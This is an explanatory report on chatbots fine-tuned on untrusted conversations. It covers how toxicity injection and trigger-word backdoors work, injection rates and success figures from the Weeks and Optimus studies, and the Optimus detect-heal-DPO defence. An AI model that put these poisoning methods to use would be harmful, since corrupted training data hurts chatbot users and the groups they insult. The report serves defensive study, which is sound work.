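# Keeping Chatbots from Learning Toxicity When They Are Fine-Tuned on Untrusted Conversations

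## How chatbots come to be trained on unvetted conversations

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in everyday language. Most chatbots today start from a large language model, a neural network trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word or word fragment. A developer who wants a chatbot for a particular purpose, such as customer support or companionship, usually takes an existing model and trains it further on conversations of the right kind. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the existing model is called the base model. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all offer fine-tuning as a service, so a company can create its own chatbot without first building a language model.

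Developers fine-tune chatbots on conversations from their own users, paid crowdworkers, public forums and datasets that other people have put online. There are often tens of thousands of these conversations, far more than a small team can read. Some contain insults, slurs, threats or replies that dismiss a user's talk of self-harm, and a model trained on them can learn to answer in the same way. In *Optimus*, a paper on defending fine-tuning against such data, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) note that the harm is a particular concern for minorities and for people with physical or mental health problems. They ask whether a developer can fine-tune a model on an untrusted dataset and keep the quality of the conversation without the model learning the toxicity.

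### From base model to chatbot

A developer first splits each conversation into contexts and replies. A reply is a single turn, and its context is the few turns before it. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, the shop asks for the order number, the customer gives it, and the shop answers that the parcel will arrive on Tuesday. With a context of three turns, the first three messages are the context and the answer about Tuesday is the reply. If the conversation continues, the developer can move forward one turn to get another example. In a chat between two members of the public, either person's message can become the reply, so the model may learn to produce what either of them wrote.

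The model then trains to predict the reply from the context. It works through the reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to the token that actually came next. For a context X and a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the quantity

L = −[log p(y₁ | X) + log p(y₂ | X, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

The loss L falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the recorded reply. It does not depend on whether that reply was helpful or abusive, and standard fine-tuning gives every example the same weight, so an abusive reply counts as much as a helpful one.

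Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computing power when the model has billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, the low-rank adapter. Developers use it widely because it needs much less computing power.

Many base models have been through instruction tuning and safety alignment before a chatbot developer fine-tunes them. Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what a prompt asks, and safety alignment teaches it to decline or deflect harmful requests. For example, Meta trained LLaMA-2-Chat, a family of models it released in 2023, on adversarial prompts paired with safe answers, and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to score answers as those people would, and the language model is trained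 to earn high scores. Meta used a reward model specifically for safety. It also had the model answer prompts with an added instruction to be safe, and then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction.

Fine-tuning changes the behaviour that safety alignment produced, whether it alters the model's original weights or adds an adapter to them. In experiments by Cheruvu and colleagues, the safety-aligned model LLaMA-2-Chat readily learned toxic replies from contaminated data.

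### Five routes into the data

Toxic conversations can reach a fine-tuning dataset in five ways, four of which involve an attacker. Security researchers call deliberate contamination data poisoning, or toxicity injection when the added data is toxic conversations. Poisoning 1% of the training set may be enough, according to earlier work cited by Cheruvu and colleagues.

The simplest method is to publish a dataset. An attacker collects conversations, mixes in toxic exchanges and uploads the result to a public repository such as Hugging Face, where any developer can download it.

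An attacker can also join a forum as an ordinary member, post toxic exchanges and wait for someone to scrape the site for training data. The attacker can't control who collects the posts or when, but earlier research on Wikipedia found this kind of poisoning feasible.

A developer who gets conversations from an outside supplier has to trust the supplier, who can poison them before handing them over.

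The fourth route is dialogue-based learning, in which a developer periodically retrains a deployed chatbot on its recent conversations with users. Attackers who pose as normal users can then write part of the next training set. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the advantages of the practice in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, drawing on their experience at Meta AI. Crowdworkers cost money and are limited in number, while conversations with the public reflect what users want to talk about and keep arriving for as long as the chatbot is online. However, crowdworkers who examined a sample of public conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3 judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all the human messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The category presumably includes mild rudeness, so the toxic share was probably smaller.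 The users also hadn't labeled their messages for safety, and a developer who trains on such a log without vetting it treats every message in it as acceptable.

Finally, toxic conversations can enter the training data without an attacker. Forums such as Reddit contain plenty of abuse, and a scraper collects it along with everything else. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) tested publicly available chatbots trained on large collections of internet text. The chatbots tended to give toxic replies to toxic queries, and some harmless queries also led to toxic replies.

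### Lee Luda

ScatterLab built the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, or "Iruda", from private conversations and gave it the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the regulator's decision. In early January 2021, users complained that it used vulgar language and made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks.

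The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that ScatterLab had taken messages from KakaoTalk, a messaging app, which it had collected through two of its other products, "Text At" and "Science of Love". The company used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people to train the chatbot's algorithms. It put a further 100 million messages, written by women in their twenties, into a database from which the chatbot selected its replies. When Luda said something offensive, it was repeating a sentence that a real person had typed in a private chat. A chatbot that composes its own replies has no such database, so abuse in its training data can affect those replies only through the model's weights.

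The commission's case concerned privacy rather than toxicity. It held that a clause about "New Service Development" in the two apps' terms did not amount to explicit consent, and in April 2021 it fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won (about 92,900 US dollars) for eight violations of the law. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded users damages of up to 400,000 won each. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the company has appealed.

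Microsoft's Tay is better known but harder to interpret. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users had got it to post racist and sexist messages. Users could tell Tay to repeat what they had said, which required no learning, and Neowin noted that some of the most hateful posts came about that way. Even so, people have often cited the episode as a case of a chatbot learning abuse from its users. Microsoft had advertised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

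### What large developers do with users' conversations

The largest developers now normally train on users' conversations. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is thinner for Amazon, because its written policies did not address the question and the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot's interface, which mentioned improving "services, including AI models".

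Anthropic was the last of the six to adopt the default. Until 2025 it trained on consumer chats only if a user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the new arrangement, which covers coding sessions as well as chats, as a choice for users of its Free, Pro and Max plans, but King and colleagues class it as an opt-out. The company keeps the data for five years if a user agrees to training, and for 30 days otherwise. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Both companies exclude business customers by default.

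In September 2026, Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as training on users' conversations by default, each with a setting to turn this off. Meta gave users in the United States no way to opt out.

These companies may train on conversations without letting their models imitate whatever users type, because some training methods have people review the conversations first. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which summarises his report, OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors to judge whether ChatGPT's replies answered the question and to mark them down for faults such as a patronising tone or flattery. A model that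 learns from ratings of its own replies is less exposed to users' abuse than one that learns to reproduce their messages. The companies publish little about how much they use each method. OpenAI says that it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, but a filter for names and addresses does not remove insults.

A smaller developer who fine-tunes a model on a downloaded or scraped dataset may have no reviewers. Research on toxicity injection mostly addresses this situation.

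### What the defender knows and trusts

Cheruvu and colleagues assume that the defender is the developer, who has a fine-tuning dataset of unverified origin. The developer trusts the base model, the training code and settings, the machines that run them and the system that serves the finished chatbot. They assume an attacker can add conversations to the dataset but cannot tamper with anything else.

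How reasonable this is depends on the developer. Someone who downloads a well-documented model from a large company and trains it on their own machines fits the description well. But a 2023 article from Virginia Tech, where most of the paper's authors work, noted that hundreds of chatbot models were available for download and that many came with no information about their origin or training. It also described attacks on developers who outsource training. Those developers cannot assume the training process is secure, and a defence that only treats the data does not protect them from these attacks.

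The defender does not know what kind of toxicity the dataset contains, or how much. This rules out the most obvious solution, which is to collect examples of the toxicity and train a filter to recognise it. Bimal Viswanath, a co-author of *Optimus*, said in the Virginia Tech article that an attacker who meets a filter for one type of toxic language can switch to another. Toxic language also changes over time without anyone planning it, so a filter that works this year may miss more next year.

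The chatbot should learn to converse from the dataset without learning its toxicity. To test a defense, the defended chatbot can be compared with one fine-tuned on the same dataset with the toxic examples removed. It should converse about as well as that chatbot and give toxic replies no more often. A filter that discards every doubtful example could keep toxic replies that rare but leave the chatbot worse at conversation, because it would also discard ordinary conversations.

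Toxicity already in the base model is a separate problem. In the *Optimus* experiments, chatbots fine-tuned on clean conversations still gave some toxic replies, which *Optimus* attributes to the base models. *Optimus* did not aim to remove this remaining toxicity or to preserve the base model's safety alignment through fine-tuning. A developer could therefore satisfy every condition above and still have a chatbot that is sometimes abusive or that agrees to requests the base model would have refused.

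The following sections examine a defence with three core measures. The developer first detects toxic examples with a classifier, which may itself be a safety-aligned language model, and then corrects them by replacing each flagged reply with a synthetic, non-toxic one. Lastly, the developer trains the model to prefer the corrected reply to the toxic one in the same context, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of one reply relative to another. Researchers at Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at San Antonio combined all three measures in Optimus, which they released as a preprint in July 2025 under the name TuneShield and presented at CODASPY, a conference on data and application security, in June 2026. They call the corrected replies "healing data". Their experiments are the fullest test of the three measures together, although the models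 they fine-tuned date from 2023 or earlier and the largest has seven billion parameters.

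## What makes a reply toxic, and how toxicity is counted

Cheruvu and colleagues count a reply as toxic if it could harm or distress a user when read together with the last few turns of the conversation. The earlier turns matter because the same words can be harmless in one conversation and cruel in another.

Some replies look safe alone but are unsafe in context. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) call these replies context-sensitive in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*. For example, "yes" is a fine answer to a user who asks whether a shop opens on Sundays, but it endorses a racial slur if the user has just called their neighbours by one and asked whether the chatbot agrees.

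The definition fits this case a little awkwardly, because a user who makes a racist remark is unlikely to be distressed when the chatbot agrees. The people harmed are the ones the remark is about. Sun and colleagues therefore separate replies that hurt the user from replies that hurt other people or groups. Cheruvu and colleagues treat both as toxic, which makes sense for a chatbot that talks to the public, since its users will include members of the insulted group.

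A friendly reply can also be toxic. Suppose a user writes that they have given away their belongings and won't need them any more, and the chatbot replies, "Lovely, a fresh start!" The reply contains no offensive words, but someone thinking about suicide could take it as encouragement.

A reply can contain offensive words without being toxic. For example, a user might ask for help with a bully's message, and the chatbot might repeat the insult while explaining why it was unfair. This reply is supportive, so it would not normally count as toxic, although the user might still be upset to read the insult again. A filter that looks for offensive words would flag it and miss the cheerful reply, which contains none. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) stopped chatbots from using any word on a list of offensive terms. Toxicity fell only slightly, because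 the chatbots could still compose offensive replies from permitted words.

Banter between friends is harder to classify. If two friends enjoy calling each other idiots, their conversation harms nobody, but a chatbot trained on it may call a stranger an idiot. The developer therefore has to ask whether a reply would hurt the chatbot's users, even if the friend who received it didn't mind. Xu and colleagues point out that what people find offensive varies between individuals and cultures, so the answer depends on who the users are. A company building a comedy chatbot could reasonably keep some examples that a counselling service should remove.

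### Dangerous requests and bad language

Toxicity is different from compliance with dangerous requests. If a user asks how to make a poison and the chatbot gives polite, accurate instructions, the reply isn't abusive, and the harm comes from what the user does next. A chatbot can also insult the user while refusing to help. Researchers use different tests for the two problems. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden escalation in conversations with chatbots, uses Sun and colleagues' dataset, DiaSafety, for harm that depends on the conversation, and MinorBench, a set of requests designed around children, for harmful instructions in innocent wording.

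Some replies fall under both descriptions, such as one that encourages a user who is planning to hurt someone. Medical advice is another borderline case. Sun and colleagues class it as unsafe when it comes from a general chatbot with no medical training, because a user may act on it. Cheruvu and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it concerns one narrow field.

Rudeness that harms no one is not toxic under the definition either. A chatbot that swears about the weather, or answers "no idea, look it up", is impolite but probably hurts no one. The datasets use a broader standard. Xu and colleagues included profanity as a type of offensive message, and counted mild words such as "stupid" as profanity. Some examples counted as toxic in the experiments are therefore probably just rude.

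### Where the toxic examples came from

Cheruvu and colleagues sorted their toxic examples into two categories and tested each separately. The offensive category contains insults, threats, hate speech, profanity and other abuse, whether open or implied. In the specialised category, the chatbot agrees with a toxic remark, expresses a biased opinion about a person or group, or ignores signs that a user is at risk. These replies are generally harder to recognise as toxic without context.

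DiaSafety supplied all of the specialised category and part of the offensive one. It contains about 11,500 pairs of one message and one reply, and 5,181 of the replies are unsafe. Most of the pairs come from Reddit, where Sun and colleagues searched forums likely to contain each type of unsafe reply. They took others from existing datasets and generated more by giving chatbots messages likely to provoke an unsafe answer.

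Crowdworkers first judged each reply without its context. Workers then read only the replies judged harmless, this time with the context, and labelled them safe or unsafe. Three workers judged each pair of context and reply, and the majority decided the label. To label agreement with toxic remarks, Sun and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise replies that express agreement, and checked a sample of its labels against human judgements.

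The table shows the four DiaSafety classes that Cheruvu and colleagues used. Kappa measures how much people agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Class | Category in Optimus | Example from Sun and colleagues | Unsafe examples | Reliability of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | Offensive | A user calls the chatbot a troll, and it answers "Aren't you?" | 878 | Kappa 0.50 |
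| Agreeing with a toxic remark | Specialised | A user applauds a man for using violence, and the chatbot agrees | 1,445 | 93% accuracy (automatic labels) |
| Biased opinion | Specialised | A user mentions flying over Cape Verde, and the chatbot bets that the people there are lazy | 981 | Kappa 0.36 |
| Ignoring risk | Specialised | A user asks if suicide is the only way out, and the chatbot calls it a good option | 940 | Kappa 0.24 |

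The low figure for ignoring risk means workers often disagreed about whether a reply had overlooked a danger. A classifier trained on these labels is therefore trained on judgements that a different group of three workers might have made differently.

Sun and colleagues also measured how much the context helps a classifier. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged examples that really are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic examples that the classifier flags. F1 is high only when both are high. Across DiaSafety's classes, a classifier given the context and the reply reached an F1 of 84.0%, and the same kind of classifier given only the reply reached 70.6%. For replies that ignore risk, the score fell from 77.2% to 59.2%. The wording of a reply therefore gives a classifier some clues even when people find the reply harmless alone, but the classifier makes many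 more mistakes without the context.

Xu and colleagues created the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset (BAD) by asking crowdworkers to chat naturally with a chatbot while trying to goad it into saying something offensive. Each conversation ran for 14 turns. The worker marked every chatbot reply as safe or unsafe and estimated how much of the population would find it unsafe, and three other people then checked the labels. The dataset has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of safe ones.

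All the annotators were English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labels based on consensus may miss things that offend a minority group. BAD is still in use, and *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), which describes a research competition, lists it among the datasets the organisers converted into contexts and replies.

The Comprehensive Abusiveness Detection Dataset (CADD) consists of English-language Reddit posts and comments, labeled using a hierarchy of abuse types. Cheruvu and colleagues used the body of each post as the context and the first comment as the reply. The Reddit users were not trying to provoke a chatbot, so CADD is closer than BAD to what a developer would scrape from a forum.

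They pooled the three sources and randomly drew 15,000 offensive examples, with 12,000 for training and 1,500 each for validation and testing. DiaSafety has only 878 examples of offending the user, so at least 94% of the offensive category must come from BAD and CADD. The specialised category has 2,200 training examples and 300 each for validation and testing.

The two categories overlap. In one BAD test conversation, a person says they make fun of old people, who are "gross", and Meta's BlenderBot answers, "Old people are gross, I agree." Agreeing with a toxic remark belongs in the specialised category, but this conversation comes from a dataset used for the offensive category. A result for the offensive category therefore partly reflects how a chatbot responds when a person invites it to agree with a toxic remark.

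### The response toxicity rate

Cheruvu and colleagues measured each chatbot's toxicity by its response toxicity rate (RTR), the percentage of its replies that a classifier labels toxic. For each category, they gave the chatbot 1,000 toxic contexts and 1,000 non-toxic ones. They fine-tuned each chatbot three times and averaged the results. Each run used the same toxic examples but a new random selection of ordinary conversations.

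The specialised test set had only 300 examples, too few for 1,000 contexts, so the rest came from the validation examples and other examples not selected for training.

The RTR for non-toxic contexts was close to zero in these experiments, so the reported figures are for toxic contexts only. An RTR of 50% means the chatbot gave toxic replies to half of a set of hostile, biased or distressed messages. If such messages made up 5% of the messages it received in real use and the rest drew no toxic replies, about 2.5% of all its replies would be toxic.

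The evaluator, the classifier that judges the replies, is a version of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. It reads the context and the reply together. Cheruvu and colleagues trained a separate evaluator for each category on the same toxic data that they used to contaminate the chatbots. This gives the evaluator an advantage over the defender's own detector, because the defender does not know what kind of toxicity to expect. The advantage is reasonable because the evaluator only measures toxicity and plays no part in the defence.

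They also tuned the evaluators for high precision, so that harmless replies would rarely be labelled toxic, but this lowered recall. The offensive evaluator has a precision of 91.27% and a recall of 59.93%, so it misses about two in five toxic examples. The specialised evaluator has a recall of 59.67%. Its precision is given as 86.06% in the main text and 80.06% in an appendix, but only the higher figure fits its reported F1 score.

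### Correcting for what the evaluator misses

An evaluator that misses 40% of toxic replies will usually report too low a rate. The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let t be the true share of replies that are toxic, r the evaluator's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of non-toxic replies that it wrongly labels toxic. The evaluator flags a share r of the toxic replies and a share f of the others:

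RTR = t × r + (1 − t) × f.

Solving for t gives

t = (RTR − f) / (r − f).

The LLaMA-2 chatbot that Cheruvu and colleagues trained on offensive data without a defence had an RTR of 50.8%. With a recall of 0.60 and no false positives, the evaluator would find only 60% of the toxic replies, so the true rate would be 0.508 / 0.60, or about 85%.

The evaluator's precision and recall, together with the size of its validation set, imply that it flags about 1.4% of harmless replies as toxic. Including this false-positive rate in the formula lowers the estimate only from 85% to 84%. False positives matter much more for a chatbot that is rarely toxic. An RTR of 2% would mean a true rate of 3.3% with no false positives, but only about 1% with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Below an RTR of about 3.5%, the evaluator would flag more harmless replies than it missed toxic ones, so the RTR would overstate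 how often the chatbot is toxic. A small difference in RTR between two well-defended chatbots is therefore weak evidence of which is less toxic.

The 85% estimate is illustrative because it assumes that the evaluator detects a chatbot's toxic replies as often as it detects the toxic examples in its validation set. This assumption can fail. In the specialised category, one undefended chatbot had an RTR of 79.8%, and dividing that by the recall of 0.597 gives an impossible true rate of 134%. The evaluator must have detected a larger share of that chatbot's toxic replies, or wrongly flagged many more harmless ones.

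Higher recall seems the more likely explanation. The chatbot and the evaluator learned from the same toxic examples, and a chatbot may mostly reproduce the common patterns in them, which are the easiest to recognise. If the same happened in the offensive category, the true rate for the LLaMA-2 chatbot would be nearer to 51% than 85%. People could settle the question by labelling a few hundred of its replies. Cheruvu and colleagues relied mainly on automatic measures, which limited how much toxic text their team had to read.

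Comparisons of toxicity rates between chatbots are more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the evaluator makes the same kinds of mistakes on each chatbot. A defence can break this condition by changing how the chatbot writes. One version of Optimus trains the chatbot on corrected replies that a language model writes to fit each context. When a user proposes legalising hate crimes, for instance, the corrected reply declines to promote hatred and suggests talking about respect. The original evaluators' data included ordinary small talk and material from the toxic datasets, but no replies like this. An evaluator might flag such a reply because it mentions hatred and follows a toxic message, which would make the defence look less effective than it was.

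Cheruvu and colleagues therefore trained new evaluators for these experiments, adding corrected replies to the training data at a rate of 30%. The offensive evaluator's recall stayed at 59.93% and its precision fell slightly, to 89.72%. The specialised evaluator reached 60% recall and 86.54% precision. The retraining could have introduced the opposite error. An evaluator that has learned to associate a gentle, sympathetic style with safety may pass a toxic reply written in that style, such as one that kindly tells a user that their prejudice is understandable. The precision and recall figures cannot rule this out, because the toxic examples used to calculate them come from Reddit users, crowdworkers and older chatbots, and few are written that way.

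## How toxic training conversations change a chatbot

Tay's failure gave little technical information about how much abuse a chatbot learns from a given amount of abusive data. To measure this, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues simulated dialogue-based learning in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (2023), with fake users trying to make the retrained chatbot toxic. They knew of no earlier systematic study of such attacks. Five of the six researchers later worked on Optimus, so the two sets of results in this section do not come from independent teams.

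### Fake users in the training data

An attacker in this setting writes only the user's side of each conversation, but the chatbot learns from that side. Training uses the users' messages, not the chatbot's own, as the replies to imitate, because a chatbot that imitates itself repeats its mistakes. If the attacker answers a remark about the weather with an insult, the next round of training includes that exchange as an example.

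Weeks and colleagues attacked two chatbots. They built the first, DD-BART, by fine-tuning BART, a language model with 140 million weights, on about 13,000 everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. The second was a version of Meta's BlenderBot with 400 million weights, which Meta had fine-tuned on conversations that emphasise empathy, knowledge and personality.

Automated programs played the fake users, and chatbots played the ordinary users because using people would have been very expensive and raised ethical problems. The simulation produced 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each chatbot. The researchers then trained five new versions of each chatbot, each on a random half of the examples. They tested only one round of retraining, so the results do not show whether toxicity builds up over several rounds.

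In an indiscriminate attack, the fake users try to make the chatbot toxic towards everyone. In a backdoor attack, they try to make it toxic only when a message contains a particular word, called the trigger.

The injection rate in this study is the percentage of conversations that the fake users attacked. Cheruvu and colleagues later counted individual examples instead. The two figures should be close for the indiscriminate attack, because the fake users made all of their turns toxic in the conversations they attacked.

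The abuse came from one of three sources: a collection of tweets, a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments, or a general language model prompted to be rude. The Reddit-trained chatbot was the most effective in most comparisons, probably because its messages fitted the conversation, which made them easier to learn. The table shows the response toxicity rate (RTR) after indiscriminate attacks with the Reddit-trained chatbot. The toxic test contexts came from Reddit threads in which an abusive comment had received an abusive reply. The non-toxic ones came from PersonaChat, a dataset of friendly conversations between crowdworkers.

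| Conversations attacked | DD-BART, toxic contexts | DD-BART, non-toxic contexts | BlenderBot, toxic contexts | BlenderBot, non-toxic contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 0.6% | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 37.8% | 3.4% | 24.4% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 52.9% | 12.2% | 34.2% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 60.5% | 22.0% | 40.1% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 66.5% | 35.4% | 42.9% | 8.7% |

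### Whether 1% is enough

Cheruvu and colleagues cite this study for their claim that making 1% of the training examples toxic is enough to inject toxicity. At that rate, DD-BART gave toxic replies to between 9.6% and 13.8% of toxic contexts, depending on the source of the abuse, and BlenderBot to just under 5%. Without an attack, both rates were below 1%. On non-toxic contexts, neither chatbot exceeded 0.2%. A very small injection can therefore teach a chatbot to reply toxically to some toxic messages, but most polite users would not notice the change.

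On toxic contexts, most of the damage happens at low injection rates. Going from 0% to 1% raised DD-BART's RTR by nine points, while going from 30% to 40% added only six. On non-toxic contexts, the first 1% made almost no difference, but going from 30% to 40% added 13 points.

Counting the examples partly explains this. Suppose a developer has 1,000 conversations with five user messages each, and ten of the conversations come from fake users whose messages are all abusive. The first message in each of those ten conversations follows something polite, and the other 40 messages follow earlier abuse. All 40 examples with abuse in the context therefore have an abusive reply, and the rate would still be 100% if the attacker controlled fewer conversations. Of the 4,960 examples with polite contexts, only ten, or 0.2%, have an abusive reply.

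If the attacker controls 300 of the conversations, that last figure rises to about 8%. At an injection rate of 30%, BlenderBot's RTR on non-toxic contexts was close to this, at 7.6%. DD-BART's was 22%, so that model probably also carried abuse over from toxic contexts to polite ones.

Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted toxicity better because of its training in empathy and other desirable traits. This is plausible, but the two chatbots differed in other ways. BlenderBot is almost three times as large, and the researchers retrained it with a higher learning rate and in batches of 128 examples instead of eight, so it went through roughly 2,800 updates, compared with 45,000 for DD-BART. Showing that empathy made the difference would require an experiment that changed only the earlier training data.

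### Toxicity tied to a trigger

A backdoor attack works only if the chatbot learns to link the trigger with abuse, so the fake users mentioned the trigger in a harmless message and became abusive in their next turn. Only 40% of the turns in an attacked conversation were toxic, so a given injection rate involved less abuse than in the indiscriminate attack.

At an injection rate of 10%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 74.8% of otherwise polite messages that contained the trigger and 1.3% of polite messages without it. At 30%, the figures were 89.6% and 3.3%. The same attack hardly worked on BlenderBot, which gave toxic replies to only 2.2% of messages with the trigger at an injection rate of 30%. When a more repetitive chatbot supplied the fake users' abuse, that figure rose to 99.5%, but BlenderBot still gave toxic replies to only 0.6% of polite messages without the trigger. Repetition also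 makes an attack easier to detect, because a developer can search the data for recurring phrases.

The claim about 1% does not hold for backdoors. At that rate, the RTR on messages with the trigger was below 0.5% in three of the four combinations of chatbot and attack. In the fourth, it averaged 7.4% but varied widely across the five training runs. Even at 10%, the attacks worked less often than backdoors in earlier research on text classifiers, which succeeded more than 99% of the time. The chatbots may have been harder to manipulate because a chatbot has to compose an abusive sentence, while a classifier only has to choose a label.

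### Three chatbots trained on contaminated data

In their main experiments, Cheruvu and colleagues mixed toxic examples into existing conversations instead of simulating fake users. The harmless conversations came from PersonaChat, in which pairs of crowdworkers chatted while playing assigned characters. Toxic examples made up 30% of the 40,000 training examples for the offensive category and 10% of the 22,000 for the specialised category (agreeing with toxic remarks, giving biased opinions and ignoring risk). The researchers used the lower rate because they had fewer specialised examples.

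Cheruvu and colleagues trained three chatbots on each set. BART and BlenderBot were the same sizes as in the earlier study, but this BART had no previous training in conversation. The researchers adjusted all the weights in both. The third chatbot was LLaMA-2-Chat, a safety-aligned model with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned it with QLoRA, a form of low-rank adaptation that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision.

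The table shows the RTR on toxic contexts without any defence. The clean figures come from chatbots that the researchers fine-tuned on PersonaChat alone.

| Chatbot | Offensive, clean data | Offensive, 30% toxic | Specialised, clean data | Specialised, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 4.6% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 69.9% |
| BART | 2.5% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 8.8% | 50.8% | 13.1% | 59.6% |

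LLaMA-2-Chat became the most offensive of the three models even though it was the only one that had been through safety alignment, so alignment did not prevent it from learning toxicity. The comparison cannot show whether alignment slowed the learning at all, because LLaMA-2-Chat was also by far the largest model and its training method was different.

BlenderBot was the hardest to make offensive, which fits the earlier study, but it reached 69.9% in the specialised category. Training in friendly conversation may do little to prevent toxicity that takes the form of amiable agreement.

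All three chatbots had a higher RTR in the specialised category, despite the lower injection rate. Specialised toxicity isn't necessarily easier to learn, though. A different evaluator judged each category, and the specialised examples all came from one dataset, DiaSafety, so the test contexts probably resembled the training examples more closely. Cheruvu and colleagues tested only one injection rate per category, so the evidence on how toxicity grows with the rate comes from DD-BART and BlenderBot, which are small by current standards.

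The absolute figures in the two studies are not comparable. Weeks and colleagues used an evaluator trained on Wikipedia comments. It detected 65.9% of the toxic comments in its own test data and may well miss replies that are toxic only in context. With no attack, BlenderBot's RTR on toxic contexts was 0.6% in their study and 4.6% or 13.1% in *Optimus*. Differences in contexts and evaluators could explain much of that gap.

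### What polite test prompts miss

The chatbots' RTR on non-toxic contexts stayed close to zero even after training on contaminated data. A developer who tried the contaminated LLaMA-2 chatbot on 1,000 polite prompts would therefore see almost no difference from the clean one, and might reasonably conclude that the dataset was safe. A much smaller test with toxic contexts would reveal the problem. Out of 100 replies from each chatbot to contexts in the offensive category, the evaluator would flag about 51 from the contaminated chatbot and nine from the clean one.

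The result for polite contexts is also narrow, because those contexts came from PersonaChat, which also supplied the harmless training examples. The chatbots had therefore trained on polite answers to this kind of small talk. Cheruvu and colleagues did not separately test neutral questions about subjects such as religion or immigration, which might be more likely to bring out what the chatbots learned from the toxic examples.

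Some of the "toxic" contexts contain nothing hostile. They come from examples with toxic replies, and the message before a toxic reply can be harmless. For example, a DiaSafety message about flying over Cape Verde drew a remark about lazy people. A polite user could therefore get a toxic reply just by mentioning certain subjects.

Backdoors are harder to find because the developer doesn't know the trigger. The BlenderBot that gave toxic replies to 99.5% of messages with the trigger would pass almost any test of polite messages without it. Weeks and colleagues did not report how their backdoored chatbots answered hostile messages without the trigger, so it is unclear whether a test with such messages would raise suspicion.

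### Toxicity after harmless training

A chatbot can become more toxic even when its new training data contains no toxic examples. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested this on six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of each model on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers that is not meant to contain anything toxic. They trained only a low-rank adapter, for one pass through the data on a single modest GPU.

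They then gave each model 2,400 prompts. A random sample of 1,000 came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for a model to continue, another 1,000 came from that collection's most toxic entries, and 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion. They used a classifier to count the outputs that were abusive toward people for belonging to a particular group. This standard is narrower than the one in *Optimus*, and the percentages are lower.

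| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' instruction tuning had made the four Llama and Gemma models less toxic, but a small amount of further training on harmless data reversed much or all of that reduction in three of them. Gemma-2-2B's toxicity rate rose tenfold, and Gemma-2B became more toxic than it had been before instruction tuning. Both Phi models also became more toxic. Llama-2's toxicity changed too little to distinguish from chance.

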